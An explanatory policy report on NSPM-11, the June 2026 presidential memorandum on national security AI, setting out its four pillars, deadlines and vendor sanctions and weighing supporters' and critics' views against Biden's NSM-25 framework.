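# Reactions in Congress and among experts to NSPM-11, Trump's June 2026 memorandum on military and intelligence AI

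## What the memo orders and what it replaced

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) is a directive on artificial intelligence (AI) that President Donald Trump signed on June 5, 2026. In it, he orders the US military, the intelligence agencies and other parts of the government with a security role to adopt AI faster and buy it from several suppliers. They must also make sure that no supplier can switch off or secretly alter a system that troops depend on. The memo, formally titled "Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise", replaces National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Joe Biden issued on the same subject in October 2024.

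Reactions in the first days ranged from welcome to alarm. Rocco welcomed the memo on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, criticized the removal of guardrails and dismissed the memo's assurances about constitutional rights as "lip service". Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz wrote separate assessments for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thought the memo required speed and safeguards together. Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden, found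 "more continuity than change" in the text but asked whether anyone would trust this White House to carry it out. By contrast, Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first.

### What kind of document it is

The name for presidential directives on national security changes with the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019) lists National Security Presidential Directives under George W. Bush, Presidential Policy Directives under Barack Obama and National Security Presidential Memoranda (NSPMs) under Trump. Trump's second administration restarted the numbering in 2025, so the same number can belong to two different memoranda, as the Federation of American Scientists points out.

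Issuing NSPM-11 as a memorandum rather than an executive order makes little legal difference. In *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (January 2000), Randolph Moss, then the acting head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, told the White House counsel that the two have the same effect, because the force of a president's action depends on its substance, not its form. Moss added that a directive stays in force after its author leaves office until a president acts again, unless the document itself provides otherwise. Biden's NSM-25 outlasted his presidency by more than sixteen months before Trump ended it with one sentence, and a later president can do the same to NSPM-11.

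The memo therefore binds agency heads, but it is not a statute. Any such directive must draw its authority from the Constitution or an act of Congress, as the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* explains. Trump invokes both in the opening line, and how Congress can respond depends on which one the directive rests on. If it rests on a statute, Congress can amend that statute, revoke the directive by law or refuse to fund it, according to the report, but Congress may be unable to repeal a directive based on the president's own constitutional powers by legislation. Lawmakers who support a directive can also write its substance into law, so that no later president can undo it alone.

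Two standard provisions at the end limit the memo's reach. The first requires agencies to carry it out within existing law and with whatever money Congress appropriates. Under the second, the memo creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company that loses a contract or a person who suspects unlawful surveillance would have to sue under some other law.

The memo is public, but Trump also ordered a classified annex "to address sensitive national security issues". EPIC's *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* (2025) notes that presidential directives need not appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and may be highly classified. By October 2025, Trump had released all but one of his second-term memoranda.

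### The four pillars

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is addressed to fifteen officials, from the secretary of state to the national cyber director. Its orders apply to the "national security enterprise", meaning the Pentagon (which the administration calls the Department of War), the intelligence agencies, and any other agency that uses national security systems or has a national security role. National security systems are, roughly, the government's classified, intelligence and military computer systems.

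Trump opens the memo by accusing earlier administrations of slowing AI adoption with "undue bureaucracy" and letting the government grow dependent on single vendors. He then sets out four policies, which he calls pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

Under the adoption pillar, agencies must look for missions where AI would help, remove "unnecessary barriers" to deploying it, and keep close partnerships with industry. The aim is to give national security staff the most advanced commercial models "without delay". The White House fact sheet published with the memo, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, lists agreements the Pentagon had already announced in May 2026 with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks.

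Under "adaptation," agencies should start with commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, large and small, and fit it to the intended use. If security or the mission rules out a commercial product, they may customize one or build their own, and should share the result across agencies where possible.

The assurance pillar holds the memo's technical standard and its most disputed sentence. Every system that agencies adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and the memo has a definition for each word. A program that picks out vehicles in drone footage can serve as an illustration:

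- Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. The program finds the vehicles in the light and terrain for which its engineers built it.
- Robustness is the ability to keep up a level of performance when circumstances vary, including outside the conditions that the designers intended. The program still works tolerably in fog or snow.
- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues a given set of objectives. Its users can set the program to look for trucks and ignore ambulances, and it does so.
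- Controllability is the ability to monitor how a system operates and what results it produces, and to correct it when necessary. If the program begins to mislabel ambulances, someone can notice and step in.

These definitions describe properties of a machine and leave open who controls it. Nguyen interprets "steerable" as steerable to the commander's intent, but the memo refers only to "a given set of objectives", without specifying whose. A system can also meet the definition of controllability without anyone approving its actions in advance. For weapons, the rules on human judgment are in a separate Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, which Trump ordered the department to update. The memo also defines "AI incident response", a term that appears nowhere else in the public text. The drafters may have needed it for the classified annex, or it may be left over from an earlier version.

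The disputed sentence, the no-disable clause, requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary is able to prevent the use of an AI system on which US personnel depend for their missions, or to disable it, degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The clause covers capability as well as conduct, so a supplier that has never cut off a customer and has promised not to would still fall short if it kept the technical means to do so.

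The White House fact sheet words the clause slightly differently. It refers to ensuring that no entity can "disable, degrade, or modify" such a system without prior approval, which suggests that a company could have an off switch if the government agreed. In the memo, the words about approval appear only beside modification, and the more natural reading is that no company may have the power to disable a system at all. The fact sheet also omits the words "prevent use of", which matter most to a company that wants to restrict by contract what the military does with its models. Such restrictions were the issue in the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with the AI company Anthropic, though the memo names no company. Where the two documents differ, the memo governs because it is the operative document.

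The rest of the assurance pillar covers test and evaluation, which means checking that a system does what it should before and after it enters service. Agencies must adopt "rigorous" security and functionality measures, including testing, evaluation, validation and verification. The pillar sets no minimum test or pass mark, and Trump left those to later guidance.

The last pillar, accountability, bars the national security enterprise from developing or using American AI to censor free speech, "embed ideological bias", or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance. All use of AI must be consistent with the Constitution, civil liberties and privacy law. Commanders and agency heads are accountable for meeting these obligations "at every level of command". The fact sheet uses stronger language, calling civil liberties and constitutional protections "non-negotiable". The surveillance ban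 adds no new category of prohibited use, since it covers only surveillance that is already unlawful or unauthorized. The memo does not define "ideological bias".

### The dated orders

Most of the work falls to later documents. Trump set eleven deadlines, four of them 90 days after signing and seven 120 days after.

| Due date | What agencies must produce or begin | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
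| September 3, 2026 (90 days) | Update of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems | Secretary of war |
| September 3, 2026 | Governance policy for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems; White House budget director |
| September 3, 2026 | Classified annex to the memo | No official named |
| September 3, 2026 | Roadmap for access to advanced computing, including a test range for AI | President's science adviser; budget director |
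| October 3, 2026 (120 days) | Procurement changes to bring in the newest models quickly from several vendors | Secretary of war; director of national intelligence; heads of agencies with intelligence units |
| October 3, 2026 | Partnerships with willing companies to secure advanced AI | Secretaries of war and energy; director of national intelligence; NSA director |
| October 3, 2026 | Joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance, with baseline security practices | Director of national intelligence; secretary of war; NSA director |
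| October 3, 2026 | Standard methods for test and evaluation | Secretary of war, through the NSA director; director of national intelligence |
| October 3, 2026 | Shared exchanges of data and models across agencies | Director of national intelligence; secretaries of war and energy; NSA director |
| October 3, 2026 | First steps toward a reserve of outside AI experts | Director of the Office of Personnel Management |
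| October 3, 2026 | AI training curriculum for national security staff | Director of national intelligence; secretary of war |

The memo requires the secretary of war to update Directive 3000.09 and review it every year as the technology changes. The updated directive must respect the chain of command and fit the four pillars. The memo does not specify whether the new version should be stricter or looser than the old one.

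The governance policy comes closest to replacing the Biden-era rules on how agencies may use AI. It must stay as close as is appropriate to M-25-21, the budget office's memorandum governing AI in the rest of the government, and must include requirements for implementation and reporting. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*, reported on June 15 that Trump had signed another policy to re-establish the Committee on National Security Systems, one of the bodies responsible for the governance policy.

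Under the memo's order on partnerships, agencies may share intelligence about threats with companies, run joint exercises in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, help to vet staff, and strengthen data center security. Participation is voluntary for the companies. One danger the memo singles out is the "malicious distillation" attack, in which an outsider trains a copycat model on a stronger model's answers. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, gave the memo's protective side as much weight as its push for adoption.

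The procurement changes and the standard test methods are both due on October 3, but the test methods are due only as a draft sent to White House officials, who will review it before any publication. The schedule does not require agencies to wait for those methods before buying new models. The general duty to test under the assurance pillar applies from the start, but each agency has to meet it with its existing methods.

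Several other orders have no deadline. The Energy Department is to develop national security uses of AI through its Genesis Mission, a program that applies AI to scientific research. Intelligence agencies must prioritize studying foreign AI, and the State Department must plan how to share the findings with allies. Agencies are also to fund research on the four properties in the assurance pillar and use special hiring and pay powers to recruit technical staff.

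### Ending contracts, and the exceptions

The memo's main sanction against companies has no deadline. The secretary of war, the director of national intelligence and other agency heads, each for the systems under their authority, must order an end to contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memo's four pillars. The sanction also covers companies that work only as subcontractors.

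Agencies may end a contract "for default or for convenience", both standard in government contracting. An agency can terminate for default when the contractor has failed to perform, and the company may then owe the government's extra costs. An agency can also terminate for convenience without any fault by the contractor, in which case the government generally pays for the work done so far. Because Trump allowed both, agencies do not have to prove a breach in every case. The order applies only "to the maximum extent permissible by law", so ordinary procurement rules still protect the contractor.

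This order applies to companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with any of the policies in section 2 of the memo. That would include a supplier whose products kept failing security tests or, in the government's view, showed ideological bias. Short accounts tend to describe the order more narrowly. The introduction to the assessments by Nguyen and Horowitz says it is aimed at companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology, which may well have been its purpose. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, a law firm's note on the memo, quotes the broader wording. The memo does not specify how many incidents make a pattern, who decides that one exists, or whether a company may respond before it loses the work.

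Agency heads may set up a process for waivers. Each waiver must have a fixed term of no more than one year and be necessary to "responsibly steward" national security. The memo's examples are urgent operational needs, test and evaluation arrangements, the sharing of threat intelligence and other mission-critical uses, all with extra oversight and steps to reduce risk. The agency head must personally report each waiver in writing, within 30 days, to the president's science adviser and national security adviser. The public text does not require any report to Congress, on waivers or any other matter, and does not address whether waivers can be renewed. If they can, an agency could keep a supplier it needs for as long as its head kept renewing the waiver.

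### What NSM-25 was

Biden signed NSM-25 on October 24, 2024, under an executive order on AI from the previous year. The memorandum, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), sets three objectives: to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI, to use powerful AI for national security "with appropriate safeguards", and to build international rules for the technology. It is much longer than NSPM-11 and covers more topics, including visas for foreign AI specialists and voluntary government testing of new models before release. Biden also ordered a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which lists prohibited uses, "high-impact" uses and minimum practices for managing risk.

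The White House fact sheet says Trump replaced NSM-25 because it burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and fostered "dangerous single-vendor dependencies". The fact sheet does not identify the mandates. The text of NSM-25 offers little support for the charge about vendors. In it, Biden told a working group to recommend simpler procurement, so that companies without experienced contracting teams could compete and the government would have access to "a wide range of AI systems". Those recommendations were due 210 days after signing, in May 2025, four months into Trump's term. NSM-25 did not tell agencies to depend on one supplier, though they may have come to do so in practice.

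Both memoranda call for faster procurement, more computing power, technical hiring, test and evaluation, and yearly review of agency guidance, and each has a classified annex. They differ most plainly in their international aims. Biden wanted a strategy for promoting shared norms on AI around the world, while Trump's only instruction on diplomacy concerns foreign AI that threatens the United States. Biden also required that the framework "be made public," a condition Trump did not set for the new governance policy.

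Trump's memo "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance", but doesn't list that guidance. It must include the framework, because NSM-25 created it. It is less clear whether the rescission also covers the guidance that NSM-25 required individual agencies to write, some of which may also rest on other authority. The rescission took effect on June 5, but the replacement policy was not due until September 3. Agencies could therefore be without a government-wide rulebook for AI in national security systems for up to 90 days, though the Constitution, statutes and standing policies such as Directive 3000.09 still bound them.

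## The case for the memo: faster adoption with testing built in

The administration argues that the most capable AI comes from private companies, and that the public can often use a new model before soldiers and intelligence analysts can. Trump calls this a "capability gap" and orders agencies to close it by adopting new models faster. Small Wars Journal read the phrase as a tacit admission that classification and slow procurement had left the military behind commercial users.

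### The White House rationale

Trump opens the White House memo by blaming earlier administrations for the delay. He argues that while they added procedures, competitors kept deploying AI and autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". If he is right, American caution does not make military AI safer overall, because it lets less careful countries take the lead. Trump also expects faster adoption to bring direct benefits, including better protection for troops and more precise operations that harm fewer civilians. He objects to relying on a single vendor mainly because he wants a supply chain that nobody can sever in wartime.

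Trump argues that the military can be trusted with this technology because of its chain of command, which he says runs from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out a mission. A Pentagon official made the same argument in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that responsibility for using an AI tool lawfully rests with its operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The Biden White House had already required military AI to operate within "a responsible human chain of command and control" in NSM-25. The two administrations differ more over which procedures should accompany that responsibility.

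The charge that Biden's procedures were bureaucratic has some basis. Under the framework his White House issued with NSM-25, an agency that wanted to use AI for a "high-impact" purpose first had to assess the risks in writing and show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. It also had to examine data quality, test the system in realistic conditions, look for harmful bias and train the operators. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system. An officer who wanted a new model in weeks could reasonably see these requirements as an obstacle.

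Those requirements, however, were binding only for high-impact uses and for decisions about federal personnel, so a program that scheduled aircraft maintenance would ordinarily not have been subject to them. The framework also left AI in autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09. Neither the memo nor the White House fact sheet names a project that Biden's rules delayed.

The military was also adopting AI quickly while NSM-25 was still in force. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for an "AI-first" fighting force, and by May the Pentagon had its agreements with eight AI companies. According to NOTUS, Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US operation against Iran. ABC News' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) also describes more routine uses, such as organizing equipment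 maintenance and supply lines. Biden's rules did not prevent very large-scale use, though agencies might have moved even faster without them.

### Nguyen's "assured intelligence"

Nguyen's case for the memo rests on the government's weak position as a customer, and does not depend on whether Biden's rules slowed anyone down. Large cloud companies built the data centers where national security agencies run their AI, and commercial laboratories built the models. The government is among the biggest buyers of a technology that, in Nguyen's words, it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". Nguyen thinks the memo is meant to manage that dependence, and rejects both "deregulation" and "acceleration" as descriptions of it.

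A buyer that cannot build the product itself needs another source of bargaining power, and Nguyen calls creating one "manufacturing leverage". The government can offer lucrative contracts and help against spies and copycats. It can also write its demands into those contracts, above all the no-disable clause, and end the contract if a company keeps defying them. It can install models from several rivals so that it does not depend on any single company.

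Nguyen puts testing at the center of the scheme because this leverage is of little use if the government cannot tell whether the product works. The memo's four required properties should mean in practice that a system is secure, that agencies test it before deployment and monitor it while it runs, and that it is "severable the moment it goes wrong". To check this, the government needs its own evaluators, standard methods, computing power and a test range. Commanders and agency heads then answer for the results. Nguyen calls this arrangement "assured intelligence", in which the government uses technology it does not control but builds the means to trust it.

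On this account, speed and safeguards are "joint requirements rather than a trade-off". A commander who doesn't know how often a targeting aid makes mistakes will either ignore it or trust it too much, so delivering it quickly without testing gains little. The memo's limit on modifications also serves both aims. Test results apply only to the version that agencies tested, so they would be worthless if a supplier could replace that version overnight. If the government must approve material changes, the results stay valid for longer.

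But approval takes time, and the adoption pillar calls for the most advanced models "without delay". AI companies update their products often, and the memo does not define what counts as a material modification. If agencies review most updates, their staff will again be using older models than the public, but if they review few, they will rely on tests of software they no longer use.

Small Wars Journal doubts that the two aims fit together so easily, because more speed has historically meant less accountability, and vice versa. It says the memo assumes that they can be "parallel processes rather than sequential gates". A gate keeps a system out of service until it passes its tests, while a parallel process lets staff use the system as testers continue to look for faults. Parallel testing suits software that changes every few months and shows some of its faults only in use, but it is a poor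 fit where the first serious error could kill someone. Biden's framework separated high-impact uses from the rest for roughly this reason. Trump's public text makes no such separation, though the governance policy he ordered for September could restore one.

### Several suppliers instead of one

The argument for buying from several companies is partly about continuity and partly about price and terms. An agency that relies on one model must accept its maker's conditions or lose the capability. An agency with three or four models already running on its networks can move the work to another, and can also switch when one company releases a better model. Nguyen points out that the Pentagon turned to other vendors after its dispute with Anthropic hardened. The eight agreements came before the memo, so Trump was partly turning an existing practice into a standing order.

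A second supplier helps only if its product is a real substitute. Breaking Defense described the memo as an invitation to every AI company but Anthropic, though it noted an exception. The National Security Agency (NSA) was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and the memo allows a waiver for such cases. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) attributes the exception to the model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities, which makes it valuable for cyber operations and hard for the NSA to give up. In cyber operations, at least, the presence of rivals had not ended the government's dependence on Anthropic, the company the Pentagon was trying to leave.

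The memo's sanction can also work against the goal of diversity, since each company that agencies exclude leaves them with fewer to choose from. And several models are not independent of one another if they all run in the same company's data centers. Trump plans to address that problem with new high-security computing facilities, which would take money and time to build.

### How much testing the text requires

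Nguyen's description of the testing is firmer than the memo. The assurance pillar requires "rigorous" testing but does not specify whether it must come before deployment or what happens to a system that fails. The Biden White House's framework specified both for high-impact AI. An agency had to confirm in a realistic setting that the system worked as intended and that its risks were under control, "or else the agency should not use the AI system". "Severable" is also Nguyen's word, not the memo's. The memo's definition of controllability calls for "corrective action as needed", which could include switching a system off but does not require it.

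Nguyen also lists independent evaluation among the parts of the new testing infrastructure, but Trump left the test methods to Pentagon and intelligence officials and did not require an evaluator from outside the agency that wants to use the system. Biden's framework called for a reviewer with no direct part in developing the system, though only "to the extent practicable".

Government testing may not be fully independent of the companies. Small Wars Journal describes an arrangement between the NSA and Anthropic in which AI specialists with security clearances work inside the agency to help evaluate and harden commercial models. This may well be the quickest way to get good tests, because few people understand a model as well as its makers do. But it also means the government relies on the companies to help check their products as well as to supply them.

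Most of the infrastructure was still a plan when Nguyen wrote in June 2026. Trump ordered a roadmap that "should include" a test range. The range and research on the four required properties depend on funding from Congress, like everything else in the memo. The standard test methods had not yet been written. Recruiting people to run the tests could also be slow. Small Wars Journal expects the planned reserve of outside experts to face trouble with security clearances, conflicts over intellectual property and competition from private-sector salaries.

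Nguyen sees the in-house approach as a break with Biden's, under which companies could volunteer their advanced models for testing by a civilian agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). That is accurate for one kind of test, meant to find out whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. Biden's NSM-25 made NIST's AI Safety Institute the main contact for companies willing to have their models tested in this way before or after public release.

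Biden had the agencies concerned, rather than the standards body, judge whether a system is good enough for a military or intelligence mission. NSM-25 states that the institute's responsibilities "do not extend" to evaluating AI for the government's own national security use. The framework required agencies to do such evaluations for high-impact uses. Biden also told the NSA to develop classified tests of whether models could aid offensive cyber operations. Testing inside the national security agencies therefore predates Trump's memo. Trump also kept voluntary testing, but put it in a separate executive order on June 2. According to Fudan University, that order lets companies give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

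Nguyen's contrast is stronger on contracts. Biden asked a working group to recommend objective measures of safety and security for the AI that agencies buy. Trump's order to end contracts with companies that defy the pillars backs assurance with a commercial penalty, which NSM-25 did not include. The penalty applies only to suppliers, not to an agency that skips its own tests.

Nguyen also credits the memo with immediately prohibiting unlawful domestic surveillance, though the law already did so. It still has some value for a president to repeat the rule and hold commanders accountable for following it, and Small Wars Journal ranks the passage among the clearest civil liberties commitments in any US policy on AI. The same article finds its enforcement weak, with no dedicated oversight body and no duty to report. The memo requires an agency head to report a waiver for a disfavored supplier,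 but not the discovery of unlawful surveillance.

Fudan University goes further and calls the memo's red lines a policy posture more than a credible commitment, because Trump did not settle whether Congress, the courts or the executive has the authority to set them. Nguyen, who is sympathetic to the memo, also finds the question unresolved but argues that the authority belongs with Congress, which should put the memo's main elements into law.

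### Other supporters

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, supported the memo mainly because it would build up the government's own abilities. In the statement Rocco published, Carson praised its attention to technical staff, secure computing, testing and new guidance on autonomous weapons. Earlier in 2026, the group had argued that the Pentagon was overlooking the need to hire AI specialists and that bureaucracy would slow its plans, which by then included creating 100,000 AI agents. This lends some support to Trump's complaint about bureaucracy, though the obstacles the group described remained in his own Pentagon a year into his term.

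Emilio Iasiello, who spent nearly 20 years as a cyber intelligence analyst, put more weight on competition with China. In OODA Loop's *The AI National Security Memorandum Strengthens U.S. Competitive Edge*, he argues that delays of months can lead to strategic disadvantages that last for years. He sees China's record of cyber espionage as another reason to support the memo, which treats AI models as assets to guard as closely as classified weapons. Iasiello disagrees with critics who think Trump discarded safeguards, arguing that Trump kept security and reorganized it "around operational effectiveness rather than compliance".

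That reply is stronger on security than on safety. The memo defines AI security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, which mainly means keeping intruders out and the service running. A model can meet that standard and still mistake a school for a barracks. NSM-25 separately defined AI safety to cover accidents, failures and misuse. Trump's memo has no such definition, though its requirements for reliability and robustness partly address the same problems. Iasiello also says the memo promotes incident response, but the public text only defines the term.

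NOTUS reported that during the Iran campaign, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school they had labeled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The strike brought scrutiny to the military's use of AI, although the report does not establish that an AI system chose the target. Testing the software alone might not have caught such an error. Biden's framework required agencies to check whether the data suited the purpose, but the public text of Trump's memo has no equivalent rule.

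Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, made a more general argument for flexible rules. He told NOTUS, in a report on the coming update of Directive 3000.09, that an AI policy can be out of date six months after its adoption. Rounds said lawmakers and officials can only try to keep up, and must take account of what adversaries are doing because US forces will have to respond to the new capabilities adversaries bring to battle. His argument supports Trump's decision to have agencies review their guidance every year, though it was not an endorsement of the memo as a whole. If Rounds is right about the pace, even a yearly review may be too slow.

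The point about adversaries is harder to turn into a rule, because how much a rival's capability should loosen American rules depends on the weapon and on how much delay a human decision would add. A country that faces swarms of autonomous drones may need defenses that react faster than a person can. But that does not mean the United States should adopt its rivals' standards of human control, which Trump himself criticizes in the memo's opening section.

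## The case that the memo removes protections for rights

NSPM-11 requires agencies to always use AI in a way that is consistent with the Constitution, civil liberties and privacy law. EPIC objected on June 9, 2026 that the memo gives them little information on how to do this. Biden's framework explained how by listing prohibited and high-impact uses and setting minimum precautions, and the memo contains no equivalent.

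The objection has merit because a general duty to respect rights leaves officials to work out what it requires in practice. Courts usually apply constitutional rules after the harm has happened, and only if the person affected finds out and sues, which is unlikely when the work is classified. A rule that makes staff compare a system's error rates across ethnic groups before using it can prevent harm that would never reach a court.

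EPIC's further claim that most of the memo's content runs contrary to protecting rights is harder to support. Much of the text concerns data centers, hiring and the theft of AI models, which affect rights only indirectly. In one passage, Trump tells agencies to prioritize research on reliable and controllable AI that fulfills mission requirements, "including constitutional protections". EPIC also doesn't mention the governance policy that Trump ordered for September 3, although in June nobody could judge what it would contain.

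### What the two sets of rules contain

The White House's 2024 framework prohibited nine uses of AI. Agencies could not let AI make the final decision on an asylum claim. They could not use it to infer someone's religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation from biometric data alone, such as a face scan, or to track people solely because they had exercised a constitutional right, for example by joining a protest. They also had to keep a human involved in the actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

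Several of the bans were closer to conditions. AI could estimate how many civilians a strike might kill if the agency had tested the system rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates. Analysts could circulate a report based solely on AI output if it carried a sufficient warning. Two other bans, on suppressing free speech and on disadvantaging people by race, sex or religion, covered only conduct that was already "unlawful". Trump's ban on surveillance has the same limitation.

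The framework's second category, high-impact uses, covered AI whose output was a principal basis for a decision that could seriously endanger rights, safety or national security. Agencies could go ahead with these uses only after taking the minimum precautions. The table compares the framework with the public text of the memo.

| | NSM-25 framework | Public text of NSPM-11 | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
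| Prohibited uses | Nine, including inferring emotions, inferring religion from biometrics alone, and final asylum decisions | Censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, and unauthorized or unlawful surveillance | Partial counterparts for speech and surveillance; none for most of the others |
| High-impact uses | Seven activities presumed high-impact, including real-time biometric tracking and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist | No such category | Left to the governance policy |
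| Minimum risk practices | Written risk assessment, data checks, realistic testing, checks for harmful bias, operator training, human oversight, monitoring | "Rigorous" testing, four required properties, staff training, accountable commanders | Counterparts for testing, training and accountability; the rest left to the governance policy |
| Reporting | Yearly inventory of high-impact uses for the national security adviser; yearly public count of waivers; yearly reports by privacy officers | Reports to two White House advisers on waivers for disfavored suppliers | Governance policy must include reporting requirements, with no content specified |
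| Who is protected | Mostly "individuals", regardless of citizenship, with references to human rights and international law | The Constitution and civil liberties in general; privacy laws "of American citizens" | Constitutional protection remains; the policy language is narrower |

The governance policy could restore much of this. It is supposed to resemble M-25-21, the civilian policy, which requires testing, impact assessments and human oversight for its own category of high-impact AI. But the drafters need to match M-25-21 only "to the extent appropriate", and they could decide that intelligence work calls for looser rules. It is unclear whether they met the September deadline.

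The memo has no equivalent for some of the old safeguards, including the bans on inferring emotions and on sorting people by biometric data, the channels for staff to report misuse, and the public count of waivers. Trump did not specifically ask the drafters to revive them. Horowitz's finding of "more continuity than change" fits the memo's passages on testing and command responsibility much better than its treatment of these safeguards.

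The memo also lacks the check for harmful bias in Biden's framework, which required agencies to find out whether a high-impact system performed much worse for some demographic groups than for others. Trump's memo does prohibit "ideological bias". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists, among his earlier actions, an order against federal use of AI models with "ideological biases or social agendas", which suggests that the phrase refers to political slant in a model's answers. If so, the ban would not cover a face-matching program that misidentifies Black women more often than white men.

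There was also an argument against having such lists at all. *Implications of Biden's national security memorandum for artificial intelligence*, from the free-market think tank R Street, warned when NSM-25 came out that limits on use might hold the United States back, because the technology was changing quickly and adversaries would not respect American guardrails. But Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked in the Biden White House, pointed out in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, that officials could update the framework much more easily than the memorandum itself. The risk of outdated rules is thus a better reason to revise the list than to abolish it.

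### One tool under both sets of rules

Suppose an intelligence agency wants to buy software that analyzes video of interviews with travelers. The software estimates from each person's face and voice whether they are afraid or angry, then combines the result with travel records to rank the travelers as possible terrorist threats.

Biden's framework would have prohibited the emotion feature unless the agency had "a lawful and justified reason" for it. The framework's only example of such a reason was supporting the health of government staff who had consented. Agency lawyers could have argued that catching a terrorist also qualified, and nothing in the text rules that out. But they would have had to make that argument, because a waiver could lift only the minimum precautions and not a ban.

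The ranking feature would have fallen into the high-impact category, which expressly included classifying a person as a suspected terrorist to inform decisions about their liberty or entry to the country. Before using it, the agency would have had to:

- write an assessment showing that the software was better suited to the task than the alternatives, and that its benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks
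- check where the data came from and whether it suited the purpose, or get enough information from the vendor to judge
- test the program in realistic conditions and, where practicable, have someone outside the development team evaluate it
- look for large differences in accuracy between demographic groups
- train the operators, including against relying too heavily on the software, and make a named human responsible for decisions

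The agency would then have had to list the program in its yearly inventory and keep monitoring it. Its chief AI officer could have waived any of these precautions for up to a year at a time if following them would have created "an unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer would have had to give written reasons and tell the national security adviser within three days.

Trump's memo has no specific rule on either feature. The White House requires the software to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and the agency has to test it. But reliability means performing "as required", and the agency decides what it requires. A program could reliably label a face as fearful and still be useless for finding terrorists, since an innocent traveler may be afraid of the interview. Biden's framework was better at catching such mistakes because the agency had to show that the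 tool would do some good.

Before Biden signed NSM-25, civil society groups warned in a letter published by the Brennan Center (2024) that even before AI was widely used, many national security programs had never been "meaningfully tested for efficacy".

The surveillance ban would stop the purchase only if using the software was already unlawful or unauthorized. If the rankings turned out to depend on religion or political speech, the Constitution might well forbid them, and the agency head would be accountable. But the memo does not require anyone to check for that pattern beforehand, though the agency's own policies or the September governance policy might.

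The two outcomes might not differ much in practice, because a careful agency could reject the software under Trump's rules and a determined one could have fielded it under Biden's with a waiver. The more dependable difference is that Biden's framework required a written record, which an inspector general or a later administration could have used to find out what the agency knew about the tool's errors and who approved it anyway. The memo does not require agencies to create one.

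An example from immigration enforcement shows why the rules on training and human oversight mattered. *Statement of Kia Hamadanchy* (2026), by a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes Mobile Fortify, a phone app that immigration agents use to scan people's faces. Officials have reportedly called an apparent match "definitive" and said that an agent may disregard a birth certificate showing American citizenship. Agents had used the app more than 200,000 times, according to reporting that Hamadanchy cited. Hamadanchy did not connect the app to NSPM-11, and neither the memo nor Biden's framework necessarily covers it. But treating a match as definitive is the kind of overreliance that the framework told agencies to train their staff against.

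### What critics had said about Biden's rules

The rules that EPIC wants back had disappointed many civil liberties groups, including EPIC. In *White House Publishes Memorandum and Framework for Governing the Use of AI* (2024), EPIC complained that oversight would take place mostly inside the agencies and that the public reporting requirement lacked detail. The ACLU said agencies would be left to "police themselves", Klepper (2024) reported for the Associated Press in *New rules for US national security agencies balance AI's promise*. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, made a similar complaint, according to Miller (2024) in *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy groups*.

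Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center examined the wording of the bans for Just Security and found most of them very narrow. The framework barred agencies from targeting people based "solely" on their exercise of constitutional rights, but an agency could usually point to some other factor. If it tracked a protester who had also traveled abroad, it could say the travel played a part. Venkatasubramanian was glad to see emotion detection on the list at all, but thought it was too early to tell whether the exceptions would be rare cases or enormous loopholes.

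Patel was also skeptical of the internal watchdogs. The Department of Homeland Security already had a civil rights office and a privacy office, and Patel thought they had consistently failed to stop abuses such as racial profiling and intelligence reports on journalists. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, objected that intelligence agencies would be "grading [their] own homework" if they ran the waiver process, and wanted a mandatory outside oversight board.

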